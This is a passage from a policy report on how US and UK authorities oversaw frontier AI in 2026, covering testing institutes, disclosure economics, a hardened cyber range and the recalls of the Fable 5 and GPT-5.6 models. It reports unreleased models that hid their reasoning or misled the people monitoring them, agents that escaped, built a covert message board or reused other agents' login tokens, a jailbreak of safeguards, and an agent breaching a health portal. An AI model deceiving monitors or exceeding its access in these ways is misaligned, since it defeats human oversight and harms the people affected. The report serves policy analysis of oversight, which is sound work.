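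The cards are good evidence that AISI's testers find real problems and that companies take them seriously. They are weaker evidence that the institutes differ in skill, because companies write the cards and the American centre may report its findings privately. The flaws they describe are also mostly ones a company would want to fix anyway, since a flaw that criminals could exploit is bad for business. Advice to delay a profitable model for months would test AISI's influence much more, and the cards give no example of a company following such advice.

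AISI's influence on ministers was clearest in its directors' letter to the prime minister, dated 29 November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors also wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that how far this would go was highly uncertain.

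Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day and called it the start of "a new conversation about AI" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). His office published the letter that afternoon, and he called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The prime minister may already have planned to speak about AI, in which case the letter supported a decision he had made. Still, few research teams can get a warning about loss of control before Parliament within a day, though no company had a new legal duty as a result.

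### What a budget can prove about ownership

A government body needs money to own a risk, so a very small budget can show that it doesn't own one. CAISI could not inspect every frontier developer, check its safety claims and respond to emergencies on $15 million a year, even if Congress gave it the legal power. A larger budget is weaker evidence of ownership. AISI has about six times as much money as CAISI but no more authority over developers, while the EU's AI Office has much stronger powers than AISI and possibly less money.

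Because both institutes are new, spending on promoting AI is a more useful comparison. Britain's 2025 spending review provided £2 billion over several years for the government's plan to expand AI, which in a typical year is several times AISI's budget. This fits the prediction that governments spend more on benefits they can count. But supercomputers and data centres cost much more than testing teams, so the difference in spending does not show that ministers care less about safety.

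Once CAISSI's two-year loan runs out, Congress would have to raise the centre's appropriation by half to keep its funding at $15 million. Some members have drafted bills to increase its budget, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

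## What AI companies know that governments do not

Neither CAISI nor AISI can make a company hand over a model, so both depend largely on what companies choose to show them. This is an information asymmetry, where one side has information relevant to a decision that the other lacks. Asymmetries also exist between agencies of the same government, and there are some facts that even the company doesn't know.

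### What stays inside the companies

The table lists the main kinds of information that officials may lack, as of early December 2026.

| Information | Who outside the company may learn it | Who usually does not |
|---|---|---|
| What unreleased models can do | Testers the company invites, such as AISI and CAISSI | Sector regulators, legislators and the public |
| How staff use models internally | California, which receives summaries of large developers' risk assessments | Most other governments |
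| How the company trains its models | The EU's AI Office, if it asks | Most outside testers |
| Tests that went badly | Outside testers, for tests they ran | Everyone else, unless the company reports them |
| Security breaches and escaped agents | The victims, and governments with reporting laws | Governments with no such law for AI, such as Britain's |

Governments mostly check models around the time of release, but a company can rely on a model for months without releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an example from August, in which Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, data generation and tasks it carried out by itself, though the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report, but they cannot easily tell how many similar models other companies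 have.

The 2025 primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies extend their safety policies to their internal use of AI models. A company would test each model for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) before staff start using it. The primer also suggests that companies tell a government about their internal systems in exchange for energy and better security. This might persuade a company that needs electricity, but one that does not could still refuse.

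The issue became more pressing on 24 November 2026, when Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought companies should stop training new ones.

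The sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But in the statements Mills quotes, the companies do not dispute the account. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) on the record that concern among employees rises with seniority and that researchers still have no reliable way to align these systems.

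If companies kept their best models to themselves, governments would know even less. An agency that reviews models shortly before release would not get to review them, while the company's staff could be using them to build the next ones.

AI companies sometimes do not know what their own systems have done. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), researchers found out only later that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face hack had built their own message board. A reporting law cannot make companies disclose what nobody has discovered, although it might give them a reason to monitor their systems more closely.

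### Missing facts and missing expertise

Officials may also have the facts but be unable to interpret them. Suppose a company tells a health ministry that its new model correctly answered 70% of the questions on a virology test. To interpret the score, the ministry's staff would need to know how well human experts do on the test, whether it covers the difficult laboratory steps, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability.

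To use a company's test score, a government needs both a way to get it, such as a legal power to demand documents, and someone who understands it, such as a virologist. A government with only one of these can look better informed than it is.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that publication alone cannot solve the problem. Many safety details are legitimately confidential, and outsiders need expert help to interpret them. Most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

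### Why companies might reveal everything, and why they stop

In theory, companies might disclose their test results even if no law required it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981, in work on sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose each company's model has a hazard between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst possible), with every value equally likely. Each company knows its own model's hazard and wants the government to believe it is low. A company can stay silent but cannot lie, because the government can verify anything the company publishes.

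If every company stayed silent, the government would assume each had the average hazard, 0.5. Every company below 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Once those companies had published, the government would infer that the silent ones had hazards between 0.5 and 1, averaging 0.75, so companies below 0.75 would publish too. The process continues until no company gains by staying silent.

This argument depends on the government knowing that each company has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers still withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, a manager may have learned nothing, and Schaefer (2022) explains in a later version that such a manager cannot prove it. Silence from an AI company could similarly mean that a test went badly or that nobody ran one.

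Now suppose that only half of the companies have measured their hazard. Let t be the level above which a company that has tested stays silent. The silent companies are then of two kinds:

- half of all companies, which have not tested and have an average hazard of 1/2
- a further (1 − t)/2 of all companies, which are hiding a result and have an average hazard of (1 + t)/2.

The government cannot tell them apart, so its estimate for any silent company is the average over both kinds:

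[1/4 + (1 − t²)/4] ÷ [1/2 + (1 − t)/2] = (2 − t²) / (4 − 2t).

A company with a hazard of exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. That gives

t² − 4t + 2 = 0, and therefore t = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59.

Companies publish every result up to about 0.59 and hide the worst 41% of measured cases. The government's estimate for silent companies is correct on average, since it combines untested models, counted at 0.5, with hidden results, which average 0.79. But the government does not know which companies have the dangerous models.

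A law requiring every company to test would change this. More generally, if a share p of companies have tested, the threshold is t = (1 − √(1 − p))/p, which gives the following results.

| Share of companies that have tested | They hide hazards above | Share of test results hidden | Share of all companies hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 49% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% | 21% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 33% | 25% |
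| 90% | 0.76 | 24% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% | 9% |
| 100% | No level | 0% | 0% |

If every company has tested and the government knows it, the government can infer that a silent company has a bad result, so companies again end up disclosing. Testing by only some companies achieves much less. Raising the share of companies that test from 50% to 90% leaves about as many hiding a bad result as before, because more companies now have one to hide.

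Requiring companies to report test results without requiring them to test could backfire, because a company can avoid bad results by not testing. A law that requires testing also has to define what counts as a test. Otherwise, a company could comply by running an easy test that finds nothing.

Real companies do not always behave as the model predicts. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI volunteered in August that it was slowing the release of Astra because it might pose critical cyber risks. An AI company can have a commercial reason to disclose such risks, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking is probably also good at work that customers pay for. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and had to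 convince investors as well as governments. A company has much less commercial reason to disclose that it cannot control its model, so OpenAI's openness about hacking ability is weak evidence that companies would volunteer that too.

The risk of a leak may encourage managers to disclose what they know, because leaks make it harder to hide. But Schaefer found that the same risk also gives them a stronger reason to withhold it, because investors trust their silence more when nothing has leaked.

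### How much outside testers see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed how companies work with outside testers. They distinguish three depths of access to a model:

- Black-box access lets testers put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
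- White-box access opens the whole system, and lets testers retrain the model to see what it can do.

Testers often get only black-box access and limited information that they may be unable to verify. They also tend to have days rather than weeks to do the work. AISI and the research organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper and longer access would reduce false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous ability. It could also reduce false alarms, because testers would have time to repeat their experiments.

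Testers sometimes do not get access to a model before its release. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, despite the voluntary agreement at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what counts as appropriate.

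Companies that allow deeper access usually negotiate a separate contract each time. Brundage and colleagues note that the public can rarely see the terms, and that developers can heavily influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They propose four levels of assurance, and current practice reaches at most the lowest. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but this is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a stake in more auditing. However, Anthropic itself reported the short testing time for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

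Finding out what share of their incidents companies report is even harder, because it requires knowing about the incidents they kept to themselves. Britain has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts among the gaps in the country's framework. When Narayan described the summer's escaped agents to Parliament, he relied on incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported themselves.

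Outside testers can also tell a company things it may not know. CyberScoop reports that AISI and Irregular told OpenAI that its models had exceeded the limits of their tests. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to recover accounts by reusing login tokens that another agent had left behind.

### AISI's hardest hacking test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published test results that show how much a government can learn when a company cooperates. The tests used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the network's security design. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI's earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but Zero Energy did not.

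The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate systems for corporate, management and research work, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the machines. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but without a login for it. The model had to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows systems there.

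| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

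A misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI intended. It let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The test is still good evidence that the models can defeat well-protected internal systems, but it is weaker evidence that they could carry out the whole attack from outside.

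AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and no security team was there to respond. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services or real users. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks the models could have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

To decide how urgently hospitals should act, an official needs to know about both GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts and the router, and needs someone who can weigh the two facts. An official might conclude from the successes alone that no company network was safe, or dismiss the result after hearing only about the router.

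The test also shows where the government still trails the companies. OpenAI said on 1 September that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability, three months before AISI published results supporting that rating. AISI may have known privately much sooner, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. But its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." All three models came from OpenAI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute expects to test other companies' frontier models in future, so on 1 December it had no comparable result for Anthropic or Google.

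### What agencies do not tell one another

What one agency learns may not reach others. The American benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, so officials need security clearance to see how it works. Those responsible for hospitals or water supplies may therefore have to plan for attacks without knowing how capable the latest models are. CAISI's unclassified reviews could have given them some of this information, but the administration told it to stop publishing them.

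An institute that signs a confidentiality agreement to gain access to a company may also be unable to pass its findings to another regulator. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators and for the security researchers who defend networks. Giving intelligence officials access to a model does little for a hospital's security team if the officials cannot tell the team what they found.

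Britain handled the Zero Energy results better. The NCSC had helped review the range, and when AISI published the results, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risks. That worked partly because AISI could publish and partly because the two bodies were already collaborating. It is less clear whether AISI's unpublished findings reach regulators such as Ofgem.

Governments also lose knowledge when people leave. ABC News reported that CAISI had lost staff by November. Departing experts take with them experience that is rarely written down, such as which test results to distrust. If they join an AI company, the company learns how officials think.

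Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's former AI adviser, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between Anthropic and ARIA, though she did not allege in her letter that any had.

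Restricting such moves has a drawback, because government needs people who know how the companies work, such as CAISSI's head of AI safety, who used to work at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. If governments applied the same rule to their own testers, they would have fewer conflicts of interest but fewer job candidates.

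### Why companies limit access

Companies have several reasons for limiting access that have nothing to do with hiding danger, including commercial secrecy. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) called information proprietary if disclosing it could change a firm's future earnings, and used the distinction to explain why firms disclose selectively. A training method is clearly proprietary, since a competitor could copy it. A failed safety test can be proprietary too, if it reveals how the company trained the model. Even a tester with only grey-box access might work out a model's size and design from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Testers who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

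Security is another reason for companies to limit outside testing. Testers often use a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, which a dishonest tester could use to plan a real attack. Testers may also learn how to get around the public version's safeguards, and criminals could steal that information from them. Companies also have to assign staff to supervise the tests, and a long review could delay a release.

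Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems. Testers can examine parts of a model through a controlled connection without holding a copy. Companies can issue accounts that expire, record what testers do and let them read sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Several of these precautions are routine in other industries, where companies show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers. Newer methods that would let a tester analyse a model without seeing its secrets are promising, but still too slow and cumbersome to use reliably on a large scale.

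Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), also writing for RUSI, recommend that security concerns not stop safety-critical evaluations. They want companies and testers to agree on common terms for levels of access, which would save some of the time both sides now spend negotiating.

AISI's incident in July, which its staff did not notice for three days, supports the companies' caution. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar escapes from their own tests. The incidents therefore support stricter security wherever anyone tests these models, rather than limiting testing to the developers.

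Companies also have much less reason to keep some facts secret than others. A company can tell officials that an agent has escaped, or that it has begun using a more powerful model internally, without revealing how it trained either one. It may need time to fix a flaw before the public hears about it, but that does not justify withholding the flaw from a government office that can keep the report secure.

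### When the owner does not know

A government body can have the duty and the authority to manage a risk and still be unable to do it. In the earlier example, where half of the companies have tested their models, a regulator required to stop any model with a hazard above 0.8 would stop none, even though one model in five is over the limit. The companies with those models have not published results, because they either have not tested or are hiding what they found. The regulator would therefore estimate their hazard at 0.59, the same as for every other company that has not published, and that is below the limit.

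The regulator could instead stop every company that publishes no test results. That would halt the models of about 71% of all companies, and 72% of the halted models would be below the limit. Companies would then have a strong reason to test and publish, so the policy would work somewhat like a testing law, but the political reaction might bring down the regulator before companies responded. With the test results, the regulator could stop only the dangerous models.

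The US order of June 2026 has a similar weakness. The NSA director has a clear duty to make determinations about covered frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily. If a company kept its most dangerous model for internal use and never asked for a determination, the director might have no chance to act.

Officials' ignorance also makes it harder to hold them to account. Thompson would judge officials partly by whether they acted knowingly, so a minister has a reasonable defence if nobody told her that a model was dangerous, but not if she demanded the test results and then did nothing. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason not to ask, unless the law requires the company to tell them.

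## Who decided when particular models caused alarm in 2026

Between April and July 2026, US officials intervened three times over access to a frontier model. No law specified who should make such decisions. The Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary, the National Cyber Director and the president's chief of staff all took part, and officials used a legal power in only one intervention. That autumn, after AI agents that had exceeded their instructions caused alarm, British ministers divided the work of responding among several bodies.

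### Mythos and the Pentagon dispute

When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April, it was already in court against the Department of War. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the department had wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred the armed forces and their contractors from using its models in military work. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using them. Fortune (2026) reported that a judge blocked Trump's instruction in March, but an appeals court left the department's label in place in April.

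The label gave the department no say over which other customers Anthropic supplied, but it made it harder for the rest of the government to use Mythos to find flaws in its own systems. Axios reported that by late April the White House was working on guidance that could relax the ban. Intelligence agencies had access by June, but many federal technology officials were still complaining that the National Cyber Director's office had not properly briefed them on how to get or use the model, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

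Anthropic itself made the first decision about releasing Mythos, giving it to 12 launch partners through Project Glasswing, which lets chosen organisations find and fix flaws in their software. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to discuss the danger, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Three days later, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

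It was unclear who was leading those officials. Bessent had become involved after banks warned that advanced models could endanger payment systems such as Fedwire, which carries almost 890,000 transfers a day (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*). His duties included protecting the financial system but not judging AI models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross coordinates cyber policy across government, and on 6 May Hassett named him as the official working with Anthropic. But according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly, and the two disagreed about their roles.

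At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to concerns about security and computing capacity. Officials used no legal power to stop the expansion. Anthropic replied that it had enough computing capacity, and it kept talking to officials. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations.

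### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Some officials already distrusted the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the approved list, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

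The sequence below draws on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and reporting by Herrera and Nolan and by Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*:

- 11 June: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards.
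- 12 June, morning: Bessent, Cairncross, chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide on a response.
- 12 June, afternoon: in three calls, officials pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow.
- 12 June, 5:21pm: Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own employees.
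- 12 June, by 10pm: Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.
- 26 June: Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the controls, and both models returned the next day.

Trump made the decision and Lutnick acted at his direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Quartz (2026) also reports that Trump personally authorised the restriction and chose Lutnick to coordinate the government's handling of it. Trump's order of 2 June gave Lutnick's department only a consultative role, and the voluntary review that the order called for was not due until 1 August, so there was no finished process to follow.

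Commerce did have export powers, and it used them to send an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order's legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick cited a statute on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's export bureau had advised that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Members of Congress had also proposed a bill to let the bureau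 regulate remote access, which suggests they thought the bureau lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority.

The letter had the effect of a recall. According to Axios, Amodei phoned Lutnick after realising that he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick said that was the goal. So the export bureau can have much more power over a developer in practice than an ordinary export restriction suggests, at least when the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer cannot tell Americans from foreigners.

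The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licences. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that they had not reviewed this letter and that the law did not require them to. The three departments therefore had no guaranteed say in the decision, while Bessent and Wiles helped shape it despite having no role in export licensing.

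### What officials knew about the jailbreak

The seriousness of Amazon's finding is disputed. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had checked it and that officials felt they had "proof". Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could, like Fable, produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, also called the government's reaction disproportionate, according to The Decoder.

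Kessler said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and that assessing models was CAISI's job. Yet CAISI seems to have had little influence on the shutdown, as Transformer reported, though it had more on the reversal. CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes, according to a US official who spoke to Axios, and the heads of various agencies approved the changes before the models returned.

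The final fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic reported that it stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, their view of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency recall. But the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews, so outsiders cannot check what its researchers concluded.

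Whether the government had already approved Fable is also disputed. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had explicit approval, while officials accused the company of failing to honour the June order. Anthropic's public statement of 12 June mentions weeks of joint testing but no approval. A formal process would at least have recorded who had agreed to what.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

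OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, Cairncross's and the science office, had asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small group. It called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

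OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners would get access and that Altman had told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced the full launch on 7 July and released the model on 9 July.

No law required OpenAI to wait. The company called its cooperation voluntary but said it did not want to release models this way in the long term. After a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light", a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions were entirely up to companies. The official was right about the law but left out the pressure on OpenAI. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model without agencies' approval,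 less than two weeks after he had forced Anthropic's models offline.

When a congressman later asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. The order of 2 June describes a voluntary review, but a company may hesitate to decline it if refusing could lead to an export letter.

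The request also divided Trump's allies. David Sacks, his former AI adviser and one of the main architects of the White House's AI policy, thought it was wrong to restrict the release. He warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### Britain's response to the escaped agents

The summer's incidents were over by the time Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made his statement to Parliament on 7 September, so he did not have to decide whether to stop a running model. He and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, would use evidence from AISI to consider whether cyber security standards needed to change. The NCSC had already published advice in August on using agents securely.

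On 12 October, Narayan announced further measures. The table combines the assignments in Narayan's September statement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) and Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

| Task | Who received it |
|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Narayan, Jarvis and the cyber minister, Liz Lloyd |
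| Work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving agents | The culture and digital department (DCMS), the NCSC and AISI |
| Strengthen defences against cyber attacks across government | Jarvis |
| Develop guidance on agents and a national cyber defence programme | The NCSC |
| Test new frontier models | AISI |
| Decide how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses | Ministers, through the cyber security bill and related rules |

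Two pilots had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in government systems. AISI had resumed testing new American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the interruption in September.

The legal changes were less certain. Muncaster reports that the bill would be amended to cover loss of control, but in its announcement the Cabinet Office promises only to "explore" strengthening it. Narayan told AI companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but he had no power to enforce this. DCMS, the NCSC and AISI would work from a shared plan if an agent escaped from a company's servers and attacked British hospitals, but the October measures did not make clear which of the three would be in charge.

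The matter was urgent because an OpenAI agent had already broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and the breach took months to detect and disclose. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan warned a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable".

### No owner, or too many claimants?

| Episode | Formal duty | Who decided | Legal power used | Result |
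|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Cyber policy and financial stability, but not model releases | Anthropic, under White House pressure | None | Limited access, which later widened |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Export controls at Commerce, with a voluntary review still under design elsewhere | Trump, through Lutnick | Export controls | Fable offline for 19 days, then back with a new safeguard |
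| GPT-5.6, June and July | The same unfinished review | OpenAI in law, with heavy influence from Lutnick and two White House offices | None | Limited preview for 13 days |
| Escaped agents, September and October | Advice and cyber security, but no duty to supervise developers | Several ministers | None over developers | New defences, plans and possible legislation |

In the American episodes, agencies acted without waiting for one another, contrary to what Buzbee's theory and the volunteer's dilemma predict. Bessent called in the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and the government's recall in June came little more than a day after Jassy's warning. This fits the rival prediction that several agencies would claim responsibility for defending against AI-assisted hacking. The volunteer's dilemma can still explain Bessent's behaviour if he expected a failure of the payment system to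 harm the Treasury far more than acting would.

The prediction that agencies would leave it to the national leader to stop a release was fairly accurate. Trump authorised the June recall, and the White House would not describe its request to OpenAI as a decision. Hood's theory of blame avoidance would also predict that denial, although the official may simply have been describing the law. The NSA's reported push for export controls is evidence against the prediction, since it suggests that at least one agency wanted a release restricted before the president took over.

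In the United States, the main problem in April and May was that too many officials claimed responsibility for cyber risk. By 18 June the dispute had got worse. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Members of Congress had written to Cairncross in May asking him to coordinate the handling of AI-discovered flaws, while Jassy took Amazon's warning to Bessent.

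People without a mandate also made some of the decisions, but this was a narrower problem. A president can direct his Commerce Secretary, and Lutnick signed the June letter under powers his department claimed to have. The GPT-5.6 request is the clearer case, because neither White House office had legal power over OpenAI. The request may also have been harder to challenge. A customer could sue over the export letter and Congress could question Kessler about it, but a court has little to review when a company says it cooperated voluntarily.

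Putting one official or agency in charge would still have left the government without an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it withdraws a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily people can discover them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first. If the government used such a scale, it would still need to decide what score justifies a recall, and it should not leave that decision to the companies.

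In Britain, by contrast, ministers did not compete publicly to be in charge. Their plans explicitly included loss of control over AI, which counts against the prediction that nobody would take responsibility for it. But the tasks were mostly to defend British systems and prepare for incidents, and nobody was assigned the power to restrain a developer.

### The case for improvising

Defenders of the American approach can point to its speed. The government acted three days after Fable's release, seven weeks before the formal review's deadline. One source told Axios that the government had held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than anyone would expect for a single technical problem. Both companies' models were widely available again by 9 July, with more testing and, in Anthropic's case, a stronger safeguard.

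The episode also led Anthropic to promise officials earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government tests. A permanent regulator might have taken months to negotiate these commitments. Informal requests are also easier to abandon if they prove mistaken than a formal licensing system, which can outlast the danger that led to it.

But speed only helps if officials stop the right model. The June order took Fable away from its users, and security researchers complained in an open letter that it had also taken the best models away from defenders. The recall prevented little harm if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, because attackers could have used other models. If the NSA was right, the government was lucky to hear about the danger in time. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy raised it on a call scheduled to discuss something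 else, although Cai and Haslett were told that Amazon was answering an official request for feedback. According to The Decoder, at least five other companies raised concerns, so the warning may not have depended on Jassy.

An export letter cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it might not affect one that a company uses only internally with American staff. The government also relied on Anthropic being willing to obey an order of doubtful legality within hours.

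Some members of Congress from both parties questioned the export bureau's approach. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for all companies. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law. Kessler answered that more regulation does not necessarily improve national security.

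### How far the evidence goes

The official letters and company statements establish the dates and the powers Lutnick claimed, but not who persuaded Trump. Public evidence on that comes mostly from anonymous officials and people close to the companies, who had reasons to blame each other. One source told Axios that Anthropic had initially refused to do anything about the jailbreak, and another said it had not refused. Several news reports also repeat the same original account, so they don't independently confirm it. Transformer mistakenly uses Cai and Haslett's list of participants in the 12 June calls to describe the government's first response to Mythos two months earlier.

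The three American episodes also took place within about three months and involved many of the same officials, and two concerned the same company. The June recall probably influenced how OpenAI responded, so the cases are not independent tests of the theories.

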